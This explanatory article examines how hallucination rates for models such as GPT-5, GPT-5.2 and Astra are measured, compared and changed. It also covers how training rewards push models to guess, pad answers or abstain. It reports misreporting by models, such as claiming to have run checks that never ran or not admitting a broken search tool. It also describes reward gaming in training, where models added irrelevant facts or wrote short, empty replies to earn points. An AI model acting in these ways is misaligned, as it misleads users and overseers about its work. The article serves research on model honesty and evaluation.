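GPT-5, from 2025, has been run on more tests, some of which differ in only one respect. OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* cover the same sets of prompts with and without web access. The charts don't define the rate, but they use FActScore and LongFact, which normally count claims.

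| Test | Tools or documents | What the rate is a share of | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, launch questions | None | Missed questions | 81% |
| FACTS Grounding | A supplied document | Responses | 30% |
| Vectara's summaries, newer articles | A supplied article | Summaries | Over 10% |
| OpenAI's prompts based on ChatGPT use, major errors | Not stated | Responses | 7.3% |
| FActScore biographies | None | Claims, presumably | 3.7% |
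| OpenAI's prompts based on ChatGPT use, all errors | Not stated | Claims | 1.1% |
| FActScore biographies | Web browsing | Claims, presumably | 1.0% |

The two rows for biographies show the effect of browsing, which removed nearly three-quarters of the errors. The weaker models in the charts had more room to improve. The highest hallucination rate for biographies was 37.7% without browsing and 5.7% with it.

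The hallucination rate also depends on what the prompts ask about. Without browsing, GPT-5's rate was about 1% on LongFact's questions about concepts, compared with 3.7% on FActScore's biographies. Many of the people in FActScore are obscure, while a question about a concept usually has a well-documented answer. Browsing also helped less with concepts, lowering the rate only to about 0.7%, because the model already made few errors on them.

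Grok 4's hallucination rate also varied on Vectara's leaderboard. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported a rate of 4.8% on the older articles, but the rate was above 10% on the newer, more difficult ones. The task and the formula stayed the same, though changes to the detector may account for part of the difference.

GPT-5's 30% on FACTS Grounding is the share of whole responses that failed, including some that failed for not addressing the request. This is a much harsher measure than the 1.1%, which is a share of individual claims, even if the underlying accuracy is similar.

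### OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has tested several models on prompts that resemble what people ask ChatGPT. The AI news site Aigazine reports results from the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI's safety document for that model. The test used thousands of prompts, and a model with web access checked the replies.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
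| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The columns probably differ because the second counts only major errors, while the first seems to count any incorrect claim. A response whose only mistake is a slightly wrong date would then raise only the first figure. So at least 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses contain a false claim.

If both figures cover the same responses, they also set an upper limit on the share of responses with any error. Suppose the average response has 20 claims. If 0.8% of claims are incorrect, that is 0.16 incorrect claims per response, so at most 16% of responses can contain one. The share with any error would then be between 5.8% and 16%. The average response must have at least seven claims (5.8 ÷ 0.8), or there would be too few incorrect claims for 5.8% of responses to contain one.

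GPT-5.2 with search had an average error rate of 38.2% on HalluHard, almost 50 times the 0.8% that OpenAI reported. HalluHard's questions cover niche subjects, and a true claim can fail because of a problem with the citation. OpenAI's judge checked for factual errors in replies to more ordinary prompts, so it would probably have passed many of those claims. OpenAI's figure is more relevant to everyday chatbot use, while HalluHard's is more relevant to collecting references for a literature review.

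OpenAI tested Astra on a different set of prompts, drawn from de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). The test measures how often the new response contains any error and how often it repeats the error the user reported. The card charts the results and says that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol, especially at the fastest settings. It does not give the number of conversations.

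OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. These rates can't be compared with the 5.8% for GPT-5.2, which came from more typical prompts and counted only major errors.

Choosing prompts in this way may also favour the newer model. Suppose two models each get five topics in 100 wrong, with no overlap. If a test uses only the five topics on which users caught the first model, that model fails all of them and the second fails none, although the two are equally accurate. The effect on Astra's lead depends on how many of the reported errors came from Sol or from models that make similar mistakes. In the same card, OpenAI acknowledges this kind of effect in its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). It says it expects older models to score lower because the attacks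 were written to defeat them, but it doesn't make the same point about hallucinations.

The test has an advantage over invented questions, since the errors occurred in real conversations and mattered enough for someone to report them. But users can report only the errors they notice, so a wrong construction time in a paragraph about the Eiffel Tower would usually go unreported.

### What a percentage reduction leaves out

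Aigazine describes the improvement in GPT-5.2 as a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30% to 40%. The six figures in its report support several different reductions:

| GPT-5.2 compared with | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47% lower | 34% lower |
| GPT-5 | 27% lower | 21% lower |

The reductions are larger against GPT-5.1 because that model did worse than GPT-5. About half of the improvement in responses since GPT-5.1 only made up for the earlier decline. With rates this low, rounding also means the 27% could be anywhere from 19% to 35%.

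A percentage reduction also doesn't show how common the errors were originally. A user who reads 100 responses from GPT-5.2 would find a major error in about six, compared with about nine for GPT-5.1. The same 34% reduction could take a model from 60 faulty responses to 40, or from three to two.

The published comparisons between Sol and Astra vary even more. Astra's rate was 45% lower on AA-Omniscience and 66% lower on the internal hallucination benchmark. In the system card, OpenAI reports a fourfold difference in misleading statements about coding work, such as claiming to have run a check that never ran. When a task needed a search tool and none was working, Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonest behaviour, and both tests omitted the standard instructions that OpenAI's products include to prevent it. Depending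 on the test, an advertisement could accurately describe Astra as hallucinating half as much as Sol or a tenth as much.

### The rate that changed twice

OpenAI temporarily changed the 4.2% figure after first publishing it. The *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the launch announcement. Copies from 2:23 p.m. to 3:11 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September list hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A copy from 5:20 p.m., after the page had become widely available, lists 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI had restored the original figures by the following evening.

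| Version | Astra | Sol | Difference in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and final | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 | 66% |
| In between | 2.0% | 9.4% | 7.4 | 79% |

The middle version made Astra's improvement look larger as a percentage, although the difference in points was smaller.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Noise of a few points would be as large as Astra's whole hallucination rate. The company also said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of what the available models can do. This explanation covered several changed scores, and Forlini reports no specific reason for the change in the hallucination figures. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, which suggests a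 change to the test or its settings more than chance variation in one model's run.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, criticised the lack of detail about this benchmark in the system card. "It doesn't even include the number of test items," they told Forlini. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a drop from 4.2% to 2% is more than chance. A drop from about eight errors to four on 200 items could easily happen by chance between two runs, but a drop from 210 to 100 on 5,000 items would be very unlikely to.

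Reuel and Hardy also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. The evidence for this is mixed. Some of the other changes favoured Astra, but OpenAI also raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test, and it finally published the less flattering hallucination rate. Vincent Sunn Chen, head of benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because models and test settings are still changing before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score, which would have answered most of the questions in this case.

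Even a stable hallucination rate may not describe the model most people use. OpenAI notes that the scores in its announcement are the best at any effort setting, and that ChatGPT's output may differ somewhat.

### How an index weighs knowledge against invention

Many readers never see a hallucination rate, only a single score that combines it with other results. Whoever builds such an index has to decide how much extra knowledge makes up for how much invention. In version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the total weight, 10% for accuracy and 5% for what it calls the non-hallucination rate. With both rates as fractions, the test adds this many points to an index that runs to 100:

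points = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

In the newer version, one percentage point of accuracy therefore counts as much as two percentage points of hallucination rate. VentureBeat reports that each part had a weight of 6.25% in version 4, so a point of either counted equally.

Two models from the time of version 4 show how much this choice matters. The wrong answers and index points in this table are calculated from the rates VentureBeat gives, and the last row applies the newer weights to the old results.

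| | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 43% |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 58% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | about 40 | about 33 |
| Net score | 13 | 10 |
| Points in the index, version 4 weights | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Points in the index, version 5 weights | 6.0 | 6.4 |

Gemini wins on the net score because it gave 11 more right answers and only about seven more wrong ones. Claude wins under both sets of index weights because the index uses the hallucination rate, which is 30 points lower for Claude. Gemini would win on the index only if accuracy had about 2.7 times the weight of the hallucination rate.

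Under the same weights, most of the credit for Astra's progress on this test would come from giving fewer wrong answers to questions it couldn't get right. Its hallucination rate was 41 points lower than Sol's, which would be worth about two index points in version 5. Its four-point gain in accuracy would be worth 0.4.

For models that already answer most questions correctly, the formula can slightly lower the score when they improve. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong, which earns 7.9 + 5 × (1 − 12 ÷ 21), or 10.04 points. Suppose it correctly answered one more question that it now declines, and made no new errors. Its net score would rise from 67 to 68. But its 12 wrong answers would be divided by 20 missed questions instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% and its index points would fall to 10.00. Dividing wrong answers by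 all questions would avoid the problem.

False details in longer work have little direct effect on the index, which excludes the legal test that checks documents for material hallucinations. AA-Briefcase, which has the same 15% weight as AA-Omniscience, asks agents to produce business documents from thousands of files. According to Artificial Analysis, the rubric judges for AA-Briefcase see the finished work but not the sources it cites, and they assess whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". A citation could pass even if the cited page doesn't support the claim. In GDP.pdf, where models answer from long documents, the judge doesn't see the source document either. A high rank on the index is therefore weak evidence that a model's reports are free of false statements.

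### What to ask about a published rate

A reader who sees a new hallucination rate should look for answers to these questions. OpenAI's announcement answers almost none of them for Astra's 4.2% rate.

- What counts as a hallucination? It could be a wrong answer, a claim without support, a bad citation or a false statement about the model's own abilities.
- What is the denominator, and does it include the questions that the model declined?
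- Do minor errors count, and what happens to claims that the evidence can't settle?
- Could the model search the web or read documents, and will it be able to in the reader's own work?
- Who chose the prompts, and did they pick ones that earlier models had failed?
- If the rate is per response, how long were the responses?
- Who or what checked the output, and how often does that checker reject true claims?
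- How many items did the test have, and which version and effort setting of the model took it?
- If the figure is a reduction, what were the two rates, and was the older model unusually bad?

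## What does each score teach a model to do?

Scores influence how models behave as well as how they rank. Developers may use a score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned points. They may also compare versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Both practices favor behavior that raises the score, which may not be the behavior the designers wanted.

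### When is a guess worth making?

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a guess never scores below an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this is why hallucinations persist through the later stages of training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it surveys give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score an abstention lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

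A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero when p × (1 − t) is larger than (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at 67%.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. An answer with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

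The paper proposes that mainstream benchmarks adopt such penalties and state the threshold in the instructions. A model that judges its own confidence well could then do best at every threshold. If the instructions don't mention the penalty, a model that tends to answer when unsure scores better when the penalty is low, and one that tends to abstain scores better when it is high.

This argument shows which strategy earns the most points, but not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from grading. A threshold helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. The paper reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. The training that would teach a model to follow a threshold may therefore make it worse at estimating its chance of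 being right.

The paper also concedes that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too few categories. Some errors are worse than others, and a model can hedge, ask a question or give a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm varies between users, so any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence that grading matters. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward that scores "I don't know" as highly as a right answer. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71% of questions to 27%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the model had to answer every question, it did as well as before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

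Under this reward, a model would earn full marks by declining every question. A second term in the training prevented this by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a weaker penalty, a similar reward could produce a model that declines far too often.

### From one answer to a long reply

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends its framework to open-ended requests by counting a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though it adds that degrees of error would be more natural. Thirty claims that are each 98% likely to be true have only a 55% chance of all being true, if errors are independent. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the model should decline the request, even though each claim is very likely true. It would need to be about 99% sure of each claim to answer.

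But a model can also leave out the claims it is unsure of. Suppose that a true claim is worth *b* points to the reader, a false one costs *c*, and an omitted one counts for nothing. Including a claim then pays if:

p > c ÷ (b + c)

If the year the Eiffel Tower opened is worth 1 point and an error loses 3, the threshold for including the year is again 75%. The number of rivets might be worth only 0.1 points to someone who asked for the year. If a wrong number did the same harm as a wrong year, the threshold for including it would be 97%. A model should therefore require the most certainty for details nobody asked for, although it is often least accurate on these.

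### Rewards with a single goal

No benchmark can measure how useful each claim is to each reader, so rewards for long answers use rougher measures, and a model can score well on each without giving a better answer. If the reward is claim precision, a bare "1889" earns as much as a full account, with less risk of error. If the reward is the number of supported claims, adding a detail with a 5% chance of being true raises the expected score, because false claims aren't penalized. A rubric also rewards guesses about the items on its list, and it ignores false statements about anything else.

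Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared several rewards in one set-up. They trained two small open models on 4,000 prompts, half of them with documents, and changed only the reward. Their grounding reward is 1 if no sentence lacks support or contradicts the evidence, and 0 otherwise. Their rubric reward depends on how many listed key points the response covers. A mixed reward gives 50% of its weight to grounding, 40% to the rubric and 10% to whether a judge prefers the response to one from the original model. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

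| Reward | Responses with full support | Key-point score | Factual sentences per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 |
| Mixed | 27% | 50% | 24.9 |

The grounding reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported responses, but the model wrote less and covered fewer key points. Its win rate in a creative writing test also fell, from 21% to 11%. In early runs with the other model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, responses became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short answers.

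Training with the rubric reward more than doubled the number of sentences that made factual claims, and 90% of responses contained at least one such sentence without support. The model trained with the mixed reward improved on the original model in both respects, but 73% of its responses still contained an unsupported sentence.

The gains did not extend to biographies that Qwen3-4B wrote from memory. At most 1% of these were fully supported, whichever reward the model was trained on. Wang and colleagues explain that this training does not supply facts the model never learned.

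Rewarding general quality doesn't solve the problem either. Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B on a judge's overall rating from 0 to 10, and the share of unsupported claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.

### Rewards that combine goals

Several teams have tried to close these shortcuts by rewarding more than one thing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a reward with up to three terms. With *F* as the number of supported claims and *T* as the number of all claims:

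reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × preference

The preference term is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and preference count. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and averaged its results over six sets of prompts:

| Terms in the reward | Claim precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against original |
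|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not reduce the number of supported claims here. One reason may be the "+ 1" in the formula, which prevents division by zero. With it, a response with one true claim scores 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5, and a response with ten true claims scores 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91, so the precision term also rewards some detail. The Eiffel Tower reply with two errors would score 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73, which is more than a bare "1889" would score.

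The model started adding irrelevant facts instead. The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate because it added true, general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The preference term largely fixed this. Compared with the original model, the version trained with precision and preference made 23% more supported claims and half as many unsupported ones, and the judge rated its answers at least as useful. However, no people checked the results, and VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores. Part of the gain could therefore come from the model learning to write claims that VeriScore tends to mark as supported.

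Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler reward, which is 0 if anything in the response contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in unsupported claims.

Across two sets of long answers, this all-or-nothing reward lowered the share of unsupported claims from 61.9% to 37.5%. A reward based on VeriScore lowered it almost as much, to 40.6%, but also reduced the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the AlpacaEval score was 53.9.

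This is a much better outcome than Wang and colleagues got from their own all-or-nothing reward, which led the model to leave out many key points. The definition of an error may explain part of the difference. A reward that punishes only contradictions lets the model make claims that the documents don't mention, whether true or false. The penalty for moving away from the original model also mattered, because when the researchers weakened it, the model earned the reward with short, uninformative replies.

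Other researchers have had mixed results with the two rewards. *Only Say What You Know* tested both on long answers scored by F1@K. Neither reward changed Qwen3-8B's average score by more than half a point, but both raised Llama 3.1 8B's by more than six points. F1@K gives little credit for removing false claims, so it may understate what these rewards achieve.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) started from the opposite problem, rubric rewards that encourage long and inaccurate replies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. In this table, precision is the share of sentences that are both correct and needed to meet the rubric.

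| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Length compared with original | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| Judge's preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| FORK (coverage and precision) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

The two general criteria in the third row require every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Adding them to the rubric hardly helped, probably because the many other criteria outweighed them. FORK, the researchers' own reward, takes the harmonic mean of coverage and precision, so a response can't make up for many false or needless sentences by covering more of the rubric. It also discourages repetition by splitting a fixed amount of credit for each criterion among all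 the sentences that address it.

FORK kept about three-quarters of the rubric reward's gain in coverage, and a judge rated its responses about as factually correct as the original model's. That is an improvement over ordinary rubric training, which made the responses much less accurate.

Other designs target more specific shortcuts. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, warns that a penalty based on the share of false statements shrinks when the model adds true statements of little value. The model's developers therefore make the factuality penalty depend on how well the answer does the medical task. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties its reward to facts that the original model could already state correctly, which should discourage guessing.

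The largest improvement came on a narrow task. *KuaFu* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long records of user behaviour, with a reward that counted omissions as well as fabrications. The fabrication rate fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, and completeness stayed close to 91.5%. The model worked from a compressed version of the records, so it did not have to recall facts from its training as it would to answer a question about the Eiffel Tower.

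### Correcting a finished answer

Another approach is to correct a model's answers without changing the model. FactCorrector, from Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, does this using the probabilities from their claim checker. A language model receives the claims that are probably false, along with the related evidence, and rewrites the answer. The language model also removes claims that the checker could not verify, some of which may be true.

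The researchers tested FactCorrector on 200 answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About half of the answers in the full dataset contain deliberate errors generated by a model. With Llama 3.3 70B, average precision rose from 78% to 97%. But the same checker guided the corrections and scored them, which probably inflates the result. On history answers that were already about 90% accurate, precision barely changed.

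People then checked 30 corrections. The original answers contained an average of 2.3 false claims and 4.4 true ones. FactCorrector corrected 67% of the false claims but lost 28% of the true ones. Per answer, it fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 true claims, a loss that a precision score does not measure.

A second test used 100 true claims for which the sources included both supporting and conflicting evidence. Ideally, FactCorrector would have changed none of them. A judge found that the meaning stayed the same for 60% to 87% of the claims, depending on the language model.

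### Flagging invented details during writing

A checker that searches for evidence is too slow to use while a model is writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity. The classifier estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date, citation or similar detail.

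On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best version scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 matches random guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71. Classifiers trained only on short answers did clearly worse on long ones.

When the classifier flagged 10% of real details, it caught 72% of the invented ones. In a report with 100 names, dates and citations, five of them invented, it would catch three or four of the invented ones and flag nine or ten real ones. Deleting everything it flagged would remove more than twice as many true details as false ones, so it would be better to have someone check the flagged details.

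Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever the classifier flagged something and having it say "I don't know" instead. On SimpleQA, reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The classifier can miss false connections between real things, such as the claim that the Empire State Building took the height record from the Eiffel Tower, which contains no invented name.

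*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses internal signals of this kind to train a model to correct flagged details or retract them by telling the user which ones are doubtful. Hallucinations fell by 58% when the system chose the best of 32 attempts. Retracting a true detail is less harmful than deleting it, because the user can still see it and look it up.

### Stating uncertainty claim by claim

A model can also learn to judge its own claims before it writes the answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, the model marks each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then bases its answer mainly on the reliable steps. To create the training examples, the researchers used VeriScore to check the model's reasoning and GPT-5 to remove or tone down anything in the answers that came from an unreliable step. This raised the precision of a sample of 1,000 answers from 68% to 80%.

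Training Qwen3-8B on such examples, and then with feedback from a stronger model, raised its average F1@K from 65.6 to 70.6. A version that learned to abstain from whole answers scored 30.2. This comparison is somewhat unfair to that version because F1@K gives no points for an abstention, but declining a whole request also withholds everything the model could have correctly said about the subject.

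The published results don't show how many true claims the method loses. Some loss is likely, because one label covers a whole reasoning step, which may contain both true and false claims. The user may also never see the labels, since the answer can omit the doubtful material.

Stating the uncertainty would preserve more of the true details, but exact probabilities can sound unnatural. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." A vaguer statement often works better. A model that doesn't know how long the Eiffel Tower took to build could write that construction began in the late 1880s, which is true and may be all the reader needs.
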